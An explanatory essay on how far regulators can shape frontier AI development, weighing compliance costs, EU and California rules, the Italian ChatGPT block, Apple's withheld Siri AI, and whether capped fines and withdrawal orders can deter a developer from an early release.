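# How far regulators can shape frontier AI development when the stakes are high

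## What regulatory leverage is, and the argument that high stakes remove it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies qualify. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, counts ten to twelve developers that spend roughly $10 billion or more a year on AI research and development. Its list includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

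Governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI companies. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and a California law on frontier developers took effect in 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom also run public bodies that test new models. People disagree about how much this changes what developers do, and some argue that it changes very little. They say companies obey rules for consumer products because obeying is cheap, whereas a delay at the frontier can cost billions and governments see the technology as a source of national power. States also have large sums at stake. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons calculated that AI could make the country's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

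### Leverage as a difference in conduct

Regulatory leverage is the degree to which a regulator can make a developer act differently from how it would have acted without the regulator. An observer only ever sees one of these two courses of action. If a company would have tested its new model for knowledge of biological weapons anyway, a law requiring the test has no leverage over testing, even if the company complies fully. If the law makes the company test for three weeks longer, the leverage is those three extra weeks.

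Leverage is therefore different from having a law or formal authority, meaning the legal power to demand documents or impose fines. A regulator with wide powers may change nothing because everyone expects it not to use them. Developers may also adjust in advance, so a regulator can change a good deal without ever fining anyone.

It is harder to tell whether voluntary agreements give regulators leverage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill. If its testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the institute has had leverage without any law, unless the developer would have found the flaw itself before release. The prospect of a law may also contribute to the goodwill.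 In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that binding rules could follow if voluntary arrangements stopped giving adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. A company that shares its models to avoid such rules is responding to the government, even though no law requires it to share them.

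Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without a rule, so evidence of leverage has to come from comparing conduct before and after the rule takes effect, or companies the rule covers with companies it doesn't. A developer's own record of why it delayed or changed a model is better evidence, if one exists.

### Training, release and use

Regulators can make rules about how a company trains a model, whether and when the company releases it, and how people use it afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed proposal, called for intervention at all three stages.

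Rules on training usually work through computing power. The AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. US export controls restrict the sale of the advanced chips that do this arithmetic. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces both measures to the assumption that scale is the main driver of what models can do. The export controls are stronger because they can leave a developer without the means to train at all, while the AI Act's threshold doesn't limit the size of the models developers can train.

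Rules on release set conditions that a finished model must meet before customers get it. Anderljung and colleagues describe options ranging from voluntary certification, to an authority that can identify and punish breaches of a safety standard, to a licence that a company needs to deploy a model. They suggest that licences might also cover development. Rules on use apply after release and cover, for example, how an employer screens job applicants with a model or whether a chatbot tells customers that it is a machine.

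*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, distinguishes between regulating the use and deployment of AI within a country, which Koonin considers feasible and already under way, and regulating the development of ever more capable systems, which Koonin considers more difficult. Rules on release may affect both. Holding back a finished model doesn't change how it was trained, but it lowers what the company can expect to earn from its next model, and so may change how the company trains that one. Release rules don't cover internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within the company long before customers see it, or without ever releasing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British report that contains the £400 billion estimate, lists internal deployment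 among the gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already on the market.

The argument about high stakes concerns training and release. Its proponents can grant that governments regulate use with some success.

### Regulators, testers and governments

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety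 unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The state's Attorney General can sue developers for breaking it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives their reports of serious safety incidents.

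CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to the page of that title from NIST, its parent institute, the center is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. AP reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the center receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head.

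The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is better funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can fine a developer or forbid a release, so strictly speaking they are testers, not regulators.

A government may have a lot of leverage over a frontier developer even when its regulators have little. Regulators such as the AI Office and California's Attorney General apply published rules, so a developer can read the rule, estimate what compliance will cost and contest a penalty in court. A government can also use executive power, through an order or a private request, and the developer may have no way of knowing in advance what officials will want. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily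 imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The White House also completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what it requires of developers.

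### The argument

Behind the argument stands a decision rule familiar from the economics of law enforcement. A company complies with a rule when

C < p × L

Here C is the compliance cost, which is everything the company gives up by obeying, including delay, lost sales, paperwork and staff. The probability of a sanction, p, is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and acts. L is the company's loss if that happens, including any fine, lost customers or order to withdraw the product.

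Invented figures show how the rule separates cheap duties from expensive ones. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and the highest fine for any breach is 3% of turnover, the ceiling that Help Net Security gives for the AI Act's labelling duties on a company of this size. The fine is then at most €600 million. If labelling AI-made images costs the developer €2 million, complying is worthwhile once the chance of the full fine exceeds one in 300. If another duty holds back a new model for three months and costs €1 billion in sales, even a certain fine is cheaper than complying. But if the regulator could also order the model off the market, at a further loss of €5 billion, complying would be worthwhile once the chance of the combined sanction passed about 18%.

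The rule takes a company to be indifferent to everything except expected money, and it treats a fine as a price. With that assumption in place, the argument has six premises:

1. Consumer-facing rules work because compliance is cheap.
2. At the frontier, compliance is very expensive.
3. Penalties are small beside the gains from a breach.
4. Regulators lack the capacity to detect breaches and prove them.
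5. Industry shapes the rules.
6. Governments want to lead in AI and fear their rivals.

Therefore, regulators cannot shape frontier development.

The premises about cost, penalties and capacity supply the values of C, L and p respectively. If all three are true, a developer will break a demanding rule. Industry influence and national rivalry come in earlier, as reasons to expect that legislators will never pass such a rule or that the government will not enforce it. Either group of premises is enough to reach the conclusion, so heavy fines make no difference if no parliament will enact the rule. Companies do obey many technology rules, and the premise about consumer products explains why this should not reassure anyone about the frontier.

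### What would count against each premise

The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deepfakes to carry a label. A company can usually meet such duties without giving up a product or a launch date, which fits the first premise. Koonin makes the same claim about countries and treaties: "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." The claim may not apply as well to companies, which answer to courts far more than states do. Evidence that companies had obeyed expensive consumer-facing rules, or widely ignored cheap ones, would count against the premise, because it would mean that something other than cost explains their conduct.

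The second premise depends on the cost of a particular duty, not on the value of frontier AI as a whole. A company with billions at stake may still be able to publish a safety document for the price of a few salaries. Records showing that developers met their duties at low cost, or ran the required tests alongside work they were already doing, would count against the premise. Costs may also fall as compliance is automated. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* considers AI systems that take over compliance tasks, and recommends that regulators automate some of their own oversight too. Automation could reduce the paperwork in C, but it could not recover sales lost during a compulsory wait.

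Evidence about penalties has to cover all of L. The third premise would be weaker if a developer had changed or withheld a model because it feared a sanction, or if regulators controlled something worth far more to developers than the largest fine. Koonin says bank supervisors have real leverage because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He thinks AI companies have no comparable dependence, because a company that found supervision intolerable could relocate or give its models away. A chokepoint is an input or permission that a developer cannot do without and that few parties control. If frontier developers turn out to depend on one that a regulator can close, the third premise fails even where fines are low.

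Staff numbers alone are weak evidence of enforcement capacity. The strongest counter-evidence would be a case in which a regulator uncovered a breach that a developer had hidden, proved it and enforced the consequences. Regulators can also make developers do some of the detection. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty is valuable because regulators learn about dangers they would not have known to look for. That raises p only if developers report candidly. Technical skill may also not be what every country lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded in a report that UK AISI has world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's summary, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement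 gap, says top research group* (2026).

Industry influence is easy to find but hard to interpret. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements on the largest AI companies. Such requirements would bind OpenAI, but, as TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* (2026) observed, a rich company can absorb expensive independent testing more easily than a poorer competitor can. Influence amounts to regulatory capture only when the industry's own actions shift regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A company's support for a rule is consistent both with capture and with the rule being good. Successive drafts that lost their costly duties after lobbying would support the fifth premise, particularly if nobody could give a public reason for the cuts. Laws that kept the duties the industry fought hardest would count against it.

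The sixth premise concerns national rivalry, and an American executive order of June 2026 fits it well. The order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and ruled out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. Koonin notes that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. A government that knowingly accepted a damaging delay for its own developers would be evidence against the premise, as would rival states that adopted similar limits and kept to them. But the wish to lead can also motivate control, because a government that regards frontier models as a source of national power has a reason to decide who may have them and when. The premise therefore supports the conclusion only if rivalry weakens a government's control over its developers more often than it strengthens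 it.

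## Compliance costs, and why consumer-facing rules are usually obeyed

In the first two premises, the compliance cost, C, is low for consumer-facing rules and high at the frontier. But only some parts of C increase with the stakes.

### What a company gives up by obeying

Paperwork is the most visible cost, since a company has to write risk assessments, keep records and prepare evidence for the regulator. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the cost of meeting a requirement from the cost of proving it has been met. Both take staff time, but a company with ten times the sales doesn't need ten times as many documents. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a survey-based estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that 68% of American companies would spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the General Data Protection Regulation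 (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that another 9% would spend more.

Engineering costs depend on how early in the production process a developer has to make a change. A developer can make a chatbot introduce itself as an AI system with a small edit to the interface. Tesla complied with a European rule on driver assistance by restricting Autopilot through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. But a rule about training data may require the developer to train the model again. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change at such an early stage "early forking", because the company splits its production process near the beginning. If it also wants to keep the old version, it pays for most of the process twice, and the added cost rises with the cost of training. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at around $4.6 million, which is tiny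 compared with a frontier developer's budget today.

High stakes matter most when a rule delays a release. The hypothetical developer in the previous section lost €1 billion in sales when a rule held back its model for three months, or about €11 million a day. If its sales were ten times as large, it would lose ten times as much each day under the same rule and tests. It may also lose its lead over competitors during the wait, unless the rule delays them too. A test that runs while engineers are still finishing the model causes no delay, so the developer pays only for the testers.

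A rule can also permanently reduce sales, by making the product less attractive or closing it to some customers, and it can add running costs that grow with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation, for which Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 people, according to one 2021 report. The cost of disclosing secrets is harder to estimate, but it is highest for the company furthest ahead. Telling a regulator how a model is trained or protected risks a leak, and having to publish the information gives it directly to rivals.

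Put roughly,

C = F + d × v + s × R + K

F is the cost of paperwork and one-off engineering. The rule delays the company by d days and costs it v per day. It also takes a share s of yearly revenue R, through lost sales or running costs. K is the value of any secrets that reach competitors. F hardly changes as a company grows, unless a rule affects training, but v, R and K all rise with the stakes. The second premise therefore holds for waiting periods, limits on sales and forced disclosure of methods. But a rule that involves no waiting, lost customers or leaked secrets stays cheap even when the developer has billions at stake.

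### When companies apply EU rules worldwide

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies apply the rules worldwide without being legally required to, and de jure when other governments copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the effect, gives five conditions for it. The EU market must be so large that companies won't abandon it. The EU must have the regulatory capacity to write workable rules and enforce them. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or they would change nothing abroad. They must apply to something that can't easily move out of the EU's reach, such as consumers, who are unlikely to emigrate to avoid them. It must also be costly for companies to maintain a separate European version of the product.

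Siegmann and Anderljung turn the last condition into a comparison of profits. A company that has already built a compliant product for Europe will sell the same product elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − D

Here R₁ is the revenue that the compliant product would earn outside Europe, and V₁ is the running cost of applying EU rules to those extra customers. R₂ and V₂ are the revenue and running costs of a non-compliant version. D is the added cost of having a second version, such as duplicate development and separate documentation. The cost of building the compliant product appears on neither side because the company has already paid it.

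Siegmann and Anderljung also look at the structure of the industry. EU rules on chemicals spread abroad because chemical companies sell across borders, while EU rules on metals did not because most metal companies sell within one region. AI resembles chemicals, since a few multinationals dominate it, and Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world market. The GDPR is an encouraging precedent. They cite a count in which 58% of popular websites gave US users two of its main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

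Companies don't necessarily follow a rule worldwide just because it costs little to obey, though. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the duty to disclose chatbots to have only a very weak effect outside Europe, because a company can show the notice only to visitors with European internet addresses. The low cost that makes a company likely to obey in Europe also makes it easy to drop the notice elsewhere. They thought a worldwide effect was more likely for some foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. This was particularly so if compliance meant changing the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, since a developer would rather not pay for two such runs. The size of frontier investment, which the second premise treats as a reason to disobey, can therefore also be a reason to build one model that satisfies the strictest large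 market.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about a draft of the AI Act, and their prediction for these models holds only if the developer stays in Europe.

### Whether a race to general AI changes the calculation

In a January 2022 forum post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, MathiasKB argues that a developer in a race would not stay in the EU. The post tests Bradford's five conditions against two possible futures. All five hold in the first, where AI improves gradually and private companies sell each improvement as a product. In the second, progress is sudden, and governments and a few companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, with most of the prize going to the winner.

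MathiasKB thinks three conditions fail in such a race. The prize is so large that a company would give up the European market to win it. The EU lacks capacity, because its member states would block rules that conflicted with their national interests and its diplomatic tools are too weak to alter a contest between outside powers. Developers can also move, since any company slowed by EU rules would either relocate or lose to a company that had. The remaining conditions, the EU's wish to regulate and the cost of making separate versions of a product, are the same in both futures.

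A company gains by leaving Europe if the resulting increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its European profits. With a hypothetical prize of €1 trillion and European profits of €5 billion, an increase of more than half a percentage point is enough. A large enough prize will outweigh any market, but only if leaving makes the company faster. Leaving saves almost no time if the European duties consist of documents and of tests that run alongside training, but it could save months if they would force the company to stop or repeat a training run. The argument that a company would leave is therefore strongest for the same duties that are expensive in the formula for C, and much weaker for the others.

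A commenter, MaxRa, doubted that companies would resist regulation so strongly. MaxRa expected executives and shareholders to worry more about controlling AI as it improved, could picture them accepting very high costs, and suggested the nuclear industry as a comparison. Companies might even welcome help from a competent outside body. This objection challenges an assumption behind C < p × L, that companies care only about money. An executive who fears the technology may welcome a rule that slows every competitor equally, and would count part of the delay as a benefit. Such a rule doesn't help much if it binds only some competitors.

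The post's author also agreed in the comments that sudden progress could happen without the other features of the race, and had combined them to keep the analysis simple. This matters for applying the argument today because the companies racing to build frontier models also sell them to consumers and businesses, and those sales help pay for the race.

### Products blocked by a regulator or withheld by a company

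On 1 April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT, stating that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns. ChatGPT was a consumer product, and the immediate sanction was the loss of a whole national market rather than a fine, so OpenAI had to satisfy the authority to get its Italian users back.

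Italy's block on ChatGPT also burdened users, and two research teams estimated how much. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. The block had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days. Other AI tools remained available, and there were tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location. The paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring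 Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days.

The losses look clearer over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer window makes this study the better guide to the effects of a lasting block, since four days in the week before Easter can't show much about a software project. However, both studies count activity on only one website, and neither measures what the block cost OpenAI.

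The losses from blocking an AI product limit a regulator's leverage because they fall on its own public. In 2023, a government could block ChatGPT for a month and programmers would lose a few per cent of their output. As people come to depend more on an AI product, a block harms them more and becomes harder for a regulator to keep in place.

A company can also withhold the product itself. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that it would not offer Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms, which requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to its devices that Siri has. Apple argued that this would expose users' messages, files and purchases to assistants that attackers could hijack. It had proposed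 launching Siri AI at once and introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary that would give rivals this access safely, but the European Commission refused.

The Commission gives a different account. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the decision to withhold the product "is Apple's and Apple's only". He said that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests, since Apple wanted to launch first and give rival assistants equal access later, while the Commission wanted both on the same day. Equal access would also reduce Apple's advantage over those rivals, whether or not its security argument is sound.

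Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, according to Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026). Apple nevertheless released its new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. At the start of December the assistant was still unavailable there on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, according to Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses*. Apple also withheld it in China, citing regulatory requirements, but released it in the United Kingdom, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple has delayed AI features in Europe before. Apple Intelligence, its earlier set of AI features, came out in October 2024 and reached Europe in March 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*.

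Apple withheld its product, an option missing from the rule C < p × L, which considers only complying and breaking the law. If W is the profit a company loses by withholding a product, the company will choose the option with the lowest cost among C, p × L and W. For Siri AI, W is probably modest. Europe accounts for nearly 27% of Apple's sales, according to PhoneArena, but Europeans can still buy the latest iPhones, so Apple loses only the sales that the assistant would have added. Switching off a feature by region also costs little. Apple even offers Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Vision Pro headsets.

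MathiasKB had expected consumer AI products to meet all of Bradford's conditions. Siri AI doesn't meet the condition that a product be hard to split between markets, and the rule has not changed the product outside Europe. The Commission has affected what Apple does in Europe, but so far Apple has withheld the assistant there instead of offering an open version. Apple may also be using the assistant's absence as a bargaining tool. According to Punto Informatico, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman believes Apple hopes frustrated customers will turn against the Commission's approach.

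A frontier developer could withhold a model from Europe in the same way, but W would be larger because a company whose main product is the model would lose most of its European income, whereas Apple can leave out one feature and still sell phones there.

### A cheap frontier duty and an expensive consumer law

The EU's disclosure and labelling duties, which fit the first premise, took effect on 2 August 2026. By the time enforcement began, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to meet the labelling duties, according to Help Net Security. Signing shows only that a company intends to comply, but so many signatures would be surprising if the duties were a serious burden.

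The more expensive parts of the AI Act are taking longer to come into force. Siegmann and Anderljung reported that the draft Act could add costs of up to 17% of the investment in a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applicants. Legislators have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. High costs can evidently weaken a rule before any company has to decide whether to break it. But high-risk systems are not necessarily frontier models, so frontier status can't explain the postponement.

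California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. A developer has to write the framework and keep it up to date, but it doesn't have to hold back a model or turn away customers. In the formula, d and s are zero, and K is small if the document leaves out sensitive details. A rough stand-in for F is $10 million, since only 9% of companies in PwC's estimate would spend more than that on the whole of the GDPR. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and development, that is 0.1% of the budget. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be only 1%. A duty that consumed 17% of the same budget would cost $1.7 billion. Neither figure comes from a frontier developer's accounts, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold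 even if either figure were far off. A company can publish a framework at this cost without changing how it trains its models.

California has also passed an expensive consumer law. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As the National Law Review describes it, the law sets default limits of one hour at a stretch and two hours a day on a child's use of such a chatbot. The company must also switch off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users of 16 and over, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The law also bans advertising that draws on what a child has told the chatbot, and it requires measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging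 the child from taking breaks.

These limits reduce the time that children spend with the product, and many companies' revenue depends on how long people use their products. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue from children, and its revenue is proportional to time. Halving their use would cost it a tenth of its revenue every year. The company must also determine the age of every user or treat all of them as children, so adults are affected too. Before it offers a new or substantially modified chatbot in California, it must complete a risk assessment, which can delay release. Many proposals for frontier models also require an assessment before release. From 2029 the company will need independent audits as well, although companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from these until 2032.

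SB 1119 therefore shows that consumer-facing rules can be expensive to follow, and SB 53 shows that frontier rules can be cheap. The cost of a duty explains more about compliance than whether it is aimed at consumers or at the frontier. But companies also compare that cost with the cost of their alternatives. Many American companies set aside millions to comply with the GDPR, and OpenAI chose to answer an Italian regulator rather than lose the Italian market. Apple left out a feature rather than comply with the DMA, although it has far more money than most companies that obey related laws.

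California's law leaves one such alternative open. A company that bars children from its chatbot avoids most of the duties, as long as it checks ages and publishes a general description of how it does so. Most of the requirements apply from 1 July 2027. Companies that earn a lot from young users will then have to choose between accepting the time limits and giving up those users. Either way, a regulator would have caused a costly change in conduct.

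## When penalties deter a frontier developer

The third premise is that penalties are small compared with the gains from a breach. The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) supplied the reasoning for both this premise and the rule C < p × L.

### A fine as a price

Becker assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if it brings more expected utility than any other use of the same time and money. Utility is the value someone places on an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

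EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a company that cares only about average profit, an offence is profitable whenever Y is greater than p × f, where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment expressed in money. Becker compared f to a price that some buyers escape, because offenders pay it only if a court convicts them. A $100 million fine that a regulator imposes one time in ten costs the same, on average, as a $10 million fee.

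Doubling the probability of a fine deters a risk-neutral company as much as doubling its size. Risk-averse people respond more to the size of a punishment, while risk-seeking people respond more to its probability. A frontier developer is probably close to risk-neutral about ordinary fines because it can easily pay them. Anthropic, for example, held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

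Becker also pointed out that catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. If offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to punish very rarely and very heavily. A legal maximum on fines rules this out. A regulator that catches one breach in ten needs a fine of more than ten times the gain to deter a breach, and it can't impose one if the maximum is lower.

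### What a month's head start is worth

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies this cap to missing documents, unreported incidents, certain false statements and breaches of the developer's own safety framework. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million while the bill was going through, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

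Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. A fine imposed in 2026 would be capped at 3% of that, or $138 million, assuming that the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, or about $5.65 billion a month.

Suppose Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping a required step, raising that month's revenue by 10%, or $565 million. If 15% of the extra revenue is profit, the gain is $85 million. The 15% is the company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The chance of the maximum EU fine would have to exceed 62% for the expected fine to outweigh this gain. Under SB 53, the state would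 have to prove 85 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain.

The table shows results for different gains. Its fourth column assumes that the Commission imposes the fine in 2027 and that Anthropic's turnover in the last quarter of 2026 equals its turnover in the third. Turnover for 2026 would then be $50.2 billion, and the ceiling on the fine would be $1.51 billion.

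| Extra revenue in the month | Gain | Chance of maximum EU fine needed, 2025 turnover | Chance needed, projected 2026 turnover | Maximum SB 53 penalties equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8.5 million | 6% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 5% | $42 million | 31% | 3% | 42 |
| 10% | $85 million | 62% | 6% | 85 |
| 20% | $170 million | Even certainty is not enough | 11% | 170 |
| 100% | $848 million | Even certainty is not enough | 56% | 848 |

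With the 2025 turnover, the fine can no longer deter the release above about 16% extra revenue, where the gain equals the whole fine. With the projected 2026 turnover, the fine could deter even a release that doubled the month's sales. The law and the breach are the same in both columns. A percentage fine is weakest against the fastest-growing developer because its past turnover is small relative to its current sales. For a company with steady sales, 3% of a year's turnover is 11 days of revenue. Anthropic grew so quickly that 3% of its 2025 turnover was worth only about 18 hours of sales by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue in that quarter was $10 billion, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its fine would lag much less behind its current sales.

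The profit margin is the weakest assumption. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter. The adjusted margin leaves out some costs. But the extra sales from an early release could be much more profitable than average if the company has already paid for the computers. If all the extra revenue were profit, a 10% increase would be worth $565 million. The $138 million fine could not then deter an early release, and the $1.51 billion fine would do so only if its probability exceeded 38%. A month's lead may also be worth more than a month's sales. thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

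The Commission may also impose a fine below the maximum. It must take into account the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine of half the maximum would have to be twice as likely to have the same deterrent effect.

Counting worldwide sales exaggerates the gain from breaking the EU rule, because a developer can hold its model back only in the EU, as Apple did with Siri AI, and release it on time elsewhere. Breaking the rule therefore gains it only a month of European sales. If Europe provides 15% of revenue, the $85 million gain falls to about $13 million, and a 9% chance of the $138 million fine is enough to deter the developer. It would then launch later in Europe, but wouldn't necessarily change the model.

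Repeated breaches can also raise the odds of a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of any continuing or repeated conduct. Suppose a developer releases four models early and each release has an independent 20% chance of discovery. The Commission then has a 59% chance of discovering at least one. If it goes on to investigate the others and fines the developer separately for all four, each release effectively carried a 59% risk. With a fifth release the risk would be 67%, enough to outweigh the $85 million gain in the first calculation. SB 53's penalties also add up, but ten violations would still cost at most $10 million.

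### Orders to withdraw a model

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can request under *Article 93* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose Anthropic had to withdraw its new model from the EU for six months, Europe provided 15% of its revenue, and half of its European sales depended on the model. At the same 15% margin, its lost profit would be about $380 million. A 22% chance of that loss outweighs the $85 million gain from releasing the model a month early worldwide.

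If the company's monthly sales were ten times as large, the gain would be $850 million and the loss from withdrawal $3.8 billion, so a 22% chance would still be enough to deter the breach. The loss grows with the gain because the regulator takes away the same sales that made the breach attractive. A fixed fine such as SB 53's doesn't grow. The AI Act's fine rises with the company's turnover, but only after a delay, and it doesn't depend on the gain from a particular breach.

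The Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, if the evidence points to a breach on first examination (a prima facie finding). The order prevents the developer from gaining from the breach, so the Commission doesn't need a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

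The threat of withdrawal is weakened by Article 101, which sets the same 3% ceiling on the fine for ignoring a requested withdrawal as on fines for other breaches. Refusing to supply information is punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and the same ceiling applies. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer that fine to an inspection that could end in a withdrawal. But an open refusal would attract attention, and a company that kept selling a model in defiance of the Commission could expect further proceedings and nervous business customers.

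Regulators have reason to hesitate before withdrawing a widely used model, because doing so would hurt people other than the developer. Imprisonment has the same drawback in Becker's analysis, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If regulators withdrew Anthropic's models, staff at these companies and many smaller customers would have to switch at short notice.

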